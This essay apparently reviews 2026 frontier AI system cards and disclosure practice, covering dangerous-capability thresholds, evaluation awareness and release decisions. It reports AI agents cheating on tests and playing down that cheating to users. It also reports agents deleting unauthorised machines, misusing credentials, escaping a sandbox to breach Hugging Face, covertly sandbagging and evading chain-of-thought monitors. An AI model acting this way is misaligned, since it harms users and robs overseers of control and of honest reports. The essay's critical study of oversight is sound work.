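Testers can't watch a model help a real terrorist, so OpenAI based its biology rating for GPT-5.6 on the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing. The company tested the model with four sets of questions and compared its scores with those of experts.

| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
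|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 43.5% |
| 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | 84.1% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The virology result looks alarming because 36 experts averaged only 22.1% on those questions, but the test only measures answers, and a novice with excellent written advice may still ruin the experiment. A model might also help in ways that no question covers, such as keeping someone motivated. Besides these tests, OpenAI drew on outside testers and earlier laboratory studies, and it wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

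The same gap exists in cybersecurity. The UK institute's judgement of Sol applied to networks with no active defenders, so it doesn't establish how Sol would perform against a bank with a security team. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, describes how companies commonly test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about broad abilities.

### Thresholds without a clear meaning

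Stein-Perlman objects mainly to how conclusions are drawn from scores. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats. Yet o3 did well on all four biology tests OpenAI reported, and matched or clearly beat the experts on three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the High threshold, or what result would have put it above.

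Other developers had the same problem. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. Stein-Perlman thinks explaining how a company interprets its results "should be easy", and it certainly takes fewer resources than better elicitation.

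By July 2026, OpenAI had met part of this demand. It published a threshold for each of four biology tests and said it would treat the GPT-5.6 models as High, as a precaution, because they passed three. It also ran three tests of biological design for the Critical level, and the models passed none. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning, but they still can't tell whether passing two of the four tests would have been enough for High. Three of the four thresholds come from expert scores at about the 80th percentile, and OpenAI does not explain in the card why a model at that level would give a novice dangerous help.

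OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards because, it says, the full report includes details that could be useful to attackers. That is a good reason to keep a safeguard's weak points secret, but a poor reason to withhold how a company combines four scores it has already published.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when better models no longer get better scores on it. OpenAI suspects this has happened to two of its four biology tests, the multiple-choice questions and the unpublished lab procedures. The best GPT-5.6 model scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both tests, though OpenAI thinks the difference may be due to chance.

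Those two results show no progress in biology, but SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 with other questions and did find some. On one of its tests, World-Class Bio, Sol scored 68.3%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. A saturated test may still show that a model is above a threshold, but it can't measure how far above.

The usual remedy is a harder test, which soon becomes too easy as well. OpenAI had replaced its hacking challenges with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, but Sol scored 96.7% on them. Each replacement also makes it harder to compare models over time, which is what a legislator would most like to do.

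### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well because it recognizes the test may behave differently with a customer. A model may also act more carelessly in a test than it would with a customer, because it treats the test as a harmless exercise.

Testers look for this awareness in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found statements that the model was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 16% of samples from Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5.

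Apollo's numbers could mean that Sol recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises them but writes about it less often, which would be worse. The numbers cannot distinguish between the two, and OpenAI acknowledged both possibilities in the card. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* called the second "far scarier".

In 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argued more broadly that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers make them appear in system cards. Models probably recognise the tests, and some could plausibly hide their abilities deliberately.

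OpenAI has some counterevidence. When it replayed real conversations, it found almost no sign of a model thinking about how someone would grade it, so this method seems less prone to the problem. When Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, its accuracy did not drop. These results make deliberate hiding less likely, at least in the situations tested. But the first result still depends on the model writing down its thoughts.

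A model can also spoil a test by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that Sol could complete half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code containing the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

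METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The judgement seems sensible, but it was not based on the test METR had set out to run.

### Behaviour that nobody rated

None of OpenAI's three rated categories covers cheating, deception or ignoring instructions. The GPT-5.6 card includes outside tests of whether Sol hides its abilities or undermines safeguards, but these fall under OpenAI's "research categories". Readers therefore see the results without a risk level, and no published threshold links those results to the release decision.

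OpenAI did report the behaviour in the card, writing that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, although the rates remained low. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. In another case, it found and used login credentials that the user had not authorised it to use. When the UK institute gave Sol an impossible task, Sol also ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

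A careful reader could learn a good deal from the card that the ratings alone (High, High and below High) did not show. Before the general release, the blogger thezvi had already picked out from the card an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" in the post *GPT-5.6*.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. Two days later, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped their isolated environment and had been communicating through unapproved channels. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems. No human had directed them to do this. Many were stuck on very hard tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

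Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model, comparable in scale to Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no system card or public rating. Sol had a smaller role. Its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page.

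OpenAI's published reports correctly described the kind of behaviour to expect from Sol, which was cheating, getting around restrictions and using credentials without permission. But the examples in the card were of single agents that overstepped while working for a user. OpenAI had not described agents that pooled their discoveries across separate tests, which let them do far more than any one agent could have done alone.

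In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use the unapproved channel. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff then decided not to stop the test. None of this appears in the card published on 9 July. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the channel or understand its significance. If so, the omission looks more like poor internal communication than concealment, but the public was uninformed either way.

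The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that OpenAI should have rated Sol Critical. OpenAI had kept Sol below Critical because the model could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. In the incident, a different model did most of the work, and many agents shared what they found over several days. These events are better evidence that a release rating leaves out much of what can go wrong before release.

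One reason is that a release rating is about a product with its safeguards on. OpenAI had reduced those safeguards for the test to see what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. Critics like Stein-Perlman reasonably want companies to try harder to bring out a model's abilities, but with a capable enough model, this also makes the test more dangerous, and the developer has to secure the test accordingly.

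OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that the system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

In its report on Sol, published two weeks earlier, METR had called it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, since OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. This was partly right, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and OpenAI's monitors flagged it well when the company ran them afterwards. But METR had also credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of internal use, and that monitoring did not cover the tests where the attack began. METR did warn that no ordinary pre-release test could establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because outsiders would need deep access to a company's systems.

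OpenAI drew a similar lesson from separate failures during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. It described them in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post results only on an internal channel, but the model got around its restrictions and published them on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour, so it paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

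The company tells critics of its tests that no fixed set can anticipate everything, so a developer should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. This approach is sensible, and it worked in that case. It also means that the tests behind a rating provide only part of the evidence that a model is safe. Much of the rest comes from internal use that outsiders rarely see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and testing in which models at Sol's level or above use tools.

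### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Such monitoring works only if a model writes down its reasoning in a form the monitor can understand. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even monitors with the full context did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol for most output lengths.

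In the UK institute's tests of Sol, monitors that could see only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning. In its messages to users, Sol often played down its cheating or didn't mention it, though it called the same behaviour cheating in its reasoning. A company that can't read the reasoning would have to rely on those less truthful messages.

OpenAI qualified the finding in Astra's system card. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which the company told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

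The fall in violations is encouraging, but OpenAI measured misbehaviour in Sol's coding work by judging the chain of thought. If it used the same method for Astra, some of the fall could be because the monitor was able to see fewer of the violations that occurred. The Critical rating in cybersecurity does not resolve this, since OpenAI has no rated category for how well it can monitor a model.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its flagship model, since it could have withheld it. The disclosure also gave outsiders something specific to debate. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped" transformers in Astra, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies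 taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

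## What safety reports contain, what they omit and when they appear

OpenAI's system card for Astra states the model's three ratings in two sentences. The rest of the card covers the tests, caveats and safeguards behind those ratings, and outsiders learned from it that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Readers can learn much more from a safety report than from a scorecard if the company includes the right information and publishes it in time.

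### Two reports from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point summary, then covers training data, use of the model inside the company, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), health advice, factual errors, alignment, monitoring and the tests behind the ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published two days earlier, has similar sections and adds a chapter on the model's welfare.

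Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with some uses in biology and cybersecurity blocked, and offers Mythos to vetted customers, with some of those blocks relaxed. The company notes throughout the card which version it tested, so readers can distinguish what the model can do from what the public version will do.

Outsiders can check some parts of these reports much better than others:

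| Part | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anthropic names its web crawler, so website owners can look for its visits | Which datasets each company used |
| Use inside the company | OpenAI lists the controls it added for Astra | How many staff used the model, and for what |
| Harmful requests | Anyone with access can try prompts on the released model | The companies' own test prompts and grading |
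| Dangerous abilities | OpenAI gives question counts, expert scores and thresholds for its biology tests | The answers to unpublished questions |
| Misbehaviour | OpenAI gives counts of flagged actions and a few examples | The private conversations behind the counts |
| Outside tests | OpenAI reports what testers found and some of their limits | Whether the company left anything out |

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from past work by its staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Sol received 73 flags and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. Because OpenAI published the counts, readers can calculate that they are consistent with a true fall of roughly 30% to 70%. OpenAI also described four of Astra's cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service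 and used it to read Slack messages.

Readers can't check whether the flags were right, or how much of the fall came from Astra's reasoning being harder to monitor.

Some of the card's most useful findings came from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of hard hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left internet access on. Astra tried, among other things, to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. It took such actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more clearly. The institute was unsure how much this meant, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. OpenAI left the finding out of its seven-point summary, where it described Astra as better aligned than Sol.

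Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing was short and Astra recognised the tests so often. Readers who know this will give the low numbers less weight, which is a good reason to print testers' caveats next to their results.

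OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further fall in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not state the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell if a later model crossed it.

Anthropic puts part of its reasoning in separate documents. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's argument about sabotage by its own models as a series of claims. The September system card refers readers to a redacted risk report from August, in which Anthropic explains why it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low".

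A one-word change like this is easy to miss. Anthropic (2026) mistakenly printed "low" in the summary of its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body. Anyone who compared the uncorrected summary with the September summary would have thought nothing had changed.

### Why length is a poor guide

Readers often treat a long report as a sign of openness. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's "giant doorstops". This view is partly right, because a company can't explain dozens of tests in five pages.

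Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages. About 40 of them report how well the model does at coding, office work, science and other tasks, and about 31 cover the company's tests under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the performance results do little to help anyone judge whether the release was safe, though customers will want them.

A single sentence in a safety report can also change how to read the rest of it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", which makes every low score in the card less certain.

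Google and Meta arrange their reports differently. According to Samadi, Google DeepMind published three documents for Gemini 3 Pro. A short model card states that the model reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, a separate report defines those levels and gives the reasons for that finding, and a supplement explains the test methods. The card is easy to read and share, but people who see only the card don't learn the reasons for its conclusion.

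Meta instead put its evidence for launching its model Muse Spark in one long report. The company wrote that the model probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk enough for release in its Meta AI product. Presenting the risk before the safeguards helps readers focus on the right question, which is whether the safeguards work. However, Samadi warns that so much detail can make readers confident before they understand the limits of the tests.

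Samadi would judge a report by whether an outsider can follow the argument from the test to the threshold, the safeguards and finally the release decision. By that standard, a ten-page report could be better than a 200-page one.

### What readers need to know about a test

In August 2025, researchers published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in safety reports. Under the standard, developers should describe each test in enough detail for an outside expert to judge how much the result means. The table compares its main requirements with what OpenAI reported about one of Astra's biology tests.

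| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI reported about Astra's virology test |
|---|---|
| The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Fixing failed laboratory work, which OpenAI thinks is a main obstacle for novices |
| The questions and how testers grade them | 322 questions written by virologists, with credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones |
| The model's safeguards during the test | A model trained to refuse some requests, with a second score that counts refusals as correct answers |
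| The score | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct |
| A human comparison | 36 experts, who averaged 22.1% |
| How the result affects the conclusion | Above the 31% threshold, one of three such results behind the precautionary High rating |

These details can reverse the meaning of a score. Astra scored 63.33% on OpenAI's 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, below the threshold of 80%. But it refused many of them, and its score was 90% when refusals were counted as correct. A report with only the first number would have suggested that Astra was weaker than experts in this area. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some refusal-adjusted scores to its safety training rather than greater ability, so a report needs to explain the higher number too.

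The number of questions matters for a similar reason. OpenAI used 350 questions for GPT-5.6 in July and 322 for Astra in September, in what appears to be the same virology test. A reader who missed this might attribute a difference in scores to the models when it came from the change in questions.

STREAM improves only the description of a test, so a developer could meet every requirement with a set of questions that has little to do with making a weapon. The standard also covers only chemistry and biology, and the September reports devote far more space to other subjects.

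Companies buying AI systems have also asked for a common format. In *Blueprints of Trust*, written at the software company Red Hat, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue that differences in structure and content confuse people comparing products. They propose giving each known hazard an identification number, as the software industry does with security flaws, and moving towards reports that computers can read. That would make it easier to track whether a developer has fixed a fault, but would help less with judgements such as Anthropic's "low", which depend on an argument.

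### Models used inside the company

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the cards are a poor source of information about unreleased ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes what developers should report about models used inside the company. These include any model that does sensitive work there, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too.

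They list questions about four subjects: what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply, and who makes and reviews the rules. Because companies may balk at the whole list, they pick out four questions that they think offer the most benefit for the least trouble:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
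- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

OpenAI addresses some of this in Astra's card, which describes encryption of saved copies of the model, alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. But the card's section on internal deployment gives no figure for human review and does not compare Astra with other models in use at the company.

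Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. A report tied to a release can miss work unrelated to it. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports their view because the main model involved had no system card.

They also consider several objections. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy or encourage rivals to race, and details of the monitoring could help attackers or the models themselves to evade it. They propose a general summary for the public and a confidential version for regulators and trusted evaluators. This would protect secrets fairly well, but it is a less convincing answer to another objection they raise, that companies might avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to disclose what they find.

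Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false claim would stay on record. This may be too optimistic. Honesty is also not enough when a company's leaders don't know about a problem or don't understand it, as OpenAI says happened before the Hugging Face breach.

### How many models have a report

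SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, counted how often nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published safety results. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted a disclosure only if the company published a specific result for a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model for safety.

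| Finding | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

(The 9 are among the 31. The remaining 13 models presumably had some safety information that did not meet the definition.)

These numbers are very low, but the companies may have tested models privately. The nine developers averaged about 95 releases each, so the total probably includes many small or specialised versions for which nobody would expect a full report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published reports for major models, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count doesn't show how large the gap between the countries is.

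The paper also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous abilities across cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how many minor versions the paper counted. A government that wanted to know whether one of these developers' models could help with a biological weapon would have to test it or ask the developer.

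### When a report comes too late

Of the 31 Chinese models with published results, 22 had none published until after launch. A late report is much less useful than a punctual one, even if the contents are the same.

A company that must publish its report by release day has to finish its tests and write down its reasons while it can still change its mind. If it writes the report afterwards, its staff are describing a settled decision and have reason to defend it. A late report also means that customers must choose whether to use the model before they know its faults, and that outside researchers lose the weeks in which a warning would help most. The delay is worst for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

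Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the best-known case of a late safety report. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The first card was short and contained little about dangerous abilities, and Google added more detail in late April.

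Google opened the model to non-paying users within days of its launch. The label "experimental" fairly describes a product that may still change, but it does not affect what people can do with the model in the meantime.

In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

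The Seoul commitments require public transparency but set no deadline for a report on a particular model, so Google had a point about the wording. Late publication also does not mean that the tests were late. But the parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise. Transparency was meant to let outsiders tell whether a company had assessed the risks properly, and for three weeks people outside Google could not.

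OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one. The company did have stronger reasoning models, and writing a full report for every minor model would waste effort. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4o, which had a card, and OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier models. It later posted some test results on a web page.

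### Practice in late 2026

By September 2026 both companies were publishing full reports for their main models on release day. OpenAI also described Astra's cybersecurity tests before the release, in a post of 1 September, and promised more details in the system card, which followed two days later. Two days is enough time for journalists to prepare questions, but not for outsiders to test anything or influence the decision to release.

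Some documents still come later. Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage on 10 February and added links to it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that day. Anthropic had already corrected the card on 6 February, so the risk report came at least four days after it.

Companies also change the reports after release. OpenAI updated Astra's card on three dates in September. On the 9th, it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. On the 22nd, it corrected Astra's scores on health questions because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. A public list of changes is good practice, but people who read the card on release day saw fewer caveats than those who read it a week later. Anyone who quotes a card should give the version's date.

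Companies now often cover smaller models and variants in a short addition to an existing report. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's card as an appendix on 22 September, and a week later did the same for dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna published on 7 October and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra published on 26 October.

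Anthropic had used this format for Claude Opus 4.1. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the same kinds of subjects as a full card, including safeguards, misuse of agents, alignment and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The format is a sensible compromise between a 200-page report and no report at all, as with GPT-4.1. Including dots was especially useful because an agent that runs all the time can cause problems that a chatbot with the same model would not.

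The drawback is that readers have to piece the argument together from several documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying signs. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk to low, so readers of the July card also need that report to know the company's current view.

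## Publishing the reasons for a release decision

A company can describe all its tests in detail without explaining why it released the model. The decision depends on the test results, but also on what else the company could have done, how much risk it was willing to accept, and who had the authority to accept it. Two companies with identical results could reasonably decide differently, for example because one is better at monitoring its users.

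Decision transparency means publishing who made the decision, which options they weighed, which risk they accepted and why. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly ask for the motives for a company's decision, the evidence behind it, and its costs and benefits. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 47% for openness about their models' risks but only 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

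Three decisions from 2026 show how much the explanations can vary, even within one company.

### A long report on a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not make the model generally available. It let a group of organisations that maintain important software use the model, but only for cybersecurity work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the card had 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it did not sell to the public.

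Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Both attackers and defenders could use this ability, so the company wanted defenders to have it first.

Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. This disclosure is useful because it shows that Anthropic could lift the restriction without breaking its policy, and that another company with the same policy and model could have sold that model to everyone. Under the policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

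The company also explained a decision outsiders would not normally hear about. Before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had held such a review.

Anthropic did not say who imposed the restriction. Under the company's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the risk assessment, but the policy didn't require the restriction. In its account of the release decision, Anthropic also didn't discuss alternatives such as a public version with the dangerous functions blocked.

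Two months later it released exactly that. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to paying customers and kept Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Perhaps the safeguards weren't ready in April, which would have been a good reason to wait. Anthropic had hinted at this when it wrote that its findings would inform the safeguards of future models, but readers had to guess whether this was the reason.

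### Astra with fewer cyber functions

Outsiders learned about Astra in stages. OpenAI gave its August warning about the model to one outlet before anyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions, and that the safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake. Readers therefore knew about one drawback of the decision two days before the release.

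eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a concrete example of the limits. The standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that someone can attack a flaw. The outlet expected OpenAI to widen access for defensive work later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

In August, OpenAI had also defended releasing such a model, on the grounds that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Anthropic had used almost the same argument in April to justify keeping Mythos Preview from the public. The need to help defenders is therefore not enough to decide how widely to release a model, which also depends on how well the safeguards work and how many defenders would go without help under a narrower release. OpenAI published figures on the safeguards, including the 91.5% refusal rate, but a reader comparing a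 broad release with a partners-only release would also need an estimate of how many defenders would be left out.

Samadi (2026) notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. But a rule about who decides can't replace an account of a particular decision, which would cover, for example, whether the advisers agreed about Astra.

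Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that Astra had no part in the attack. Customers deciding whether to trust Astra would want to know both facts.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, known from an interview

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Most of what outsiders learned came from the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports her explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

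Readers learn more about the choice OpenAI faced from Jain's frank account of its difficulty than they would have from a table of scores. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become less likely to give up before it finished a task, but also sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. A model trained to push through obstacles may treat a user's limits as another obstacle.

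The news reports do not give GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or describe the standard it failed to meet. Outsiders could not tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether OpenAI had considered releasing it to a few customers. Other developers could not run the same tests on their own models.

Without a first-hand document, readers could also easily mix up the evidence. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the cancellation alongside the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Astra carried out more simulated attacks than earlier models. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, but a hurried reader could think that a government body had tested the cancelled model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* clears up a similar confusion by including OpenAI's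 statement that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that got around network restrictions during training on 20 September.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Access for selected partners only | Broad release, with advanced cyber functions for testers | No release |
| Main source for outsiders | Anthropic's system card | OpenAI's posts and system card, after early news in Axios | A newspaper interview with one OpenAI executive |
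| Reason given | Defenders should have the model before attackers | The model can help defenders, and safeguards limit misuse | More deception and less respect for the user's limits |
| Role of the company's framework | Did not require the restriction | Required sufficient safeguards before release | The reasons given fall outside the three rated categories |
| What remained unclear | Why Anthropic did not offer a restricted public version | How OpenAI compared a broad release with a narrower one | The test results and the standard |

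In both cases where a company held a model back, its stated reasons went beyond the thresholds in its safety framework. That speaks well of the people involved. But a company can stop being stricter than its policy requires without notice, so anyone who studies only the frameworks will misjudge how strict these companies' decisions are, in either direction.

### Reports that don't depend on a launch

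A company that cancels a product may never publish a system card for it. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, partly address this gap. Each report covers all the company's models at the time, rather than the single model covered by a system card, and describes the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. If Anthropic then releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an explanation of how that model changes the analysis.

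Under version 3.1 of the policy, as Samadi describes it, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models and certain internal ones. The company's experts draft the report and seek comments inside and outside the company, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve any report that relies heavily on arguments about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists.

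Each report must include a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risks. This comes close to decision transparency, because the company has to state which risk it accepts and identify the people or offices giving approval. The weakness is that the chief executive, who has strong commercial reasons to launch, is one of the people approving the argument for launching. Samadi notes that a later version of the policy gave the trust a stronger role in requesting outside reviews.

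The change also altered what readers learn from each system card. Under the older policy, Anthropic had to determine whether a model needed the safeguards of a particular AI Safety Level, so it sorted its tests by whether they could rule a threshold in or out. Anthropic must still address its thresholds, but it now puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. In the Mythos Preview card, the company admits that the model had become too capable for many of its most objective tests. It relied more on performance trends, which it calls noisy, and on reports from its staff, which it calls inherently subjective.

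The decision depended less on the scores and more on the company's judgement. That makes published reasons more valuable, since readers can no longer work out the conclusion from the results. It also makes the conclusions less stable. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Without a recurring report, the company might have had no obvious place to announce the rise to low in August.

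### What publication is supposed to achieve

Supporters of disclosure make several distinct arguments, and the record supports some of them much better than others.

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that without better information, policymakers can't choose sensible goals for regulation, let alone build the institutions to pursue them. They point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Some of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument comes partly from within the industry.

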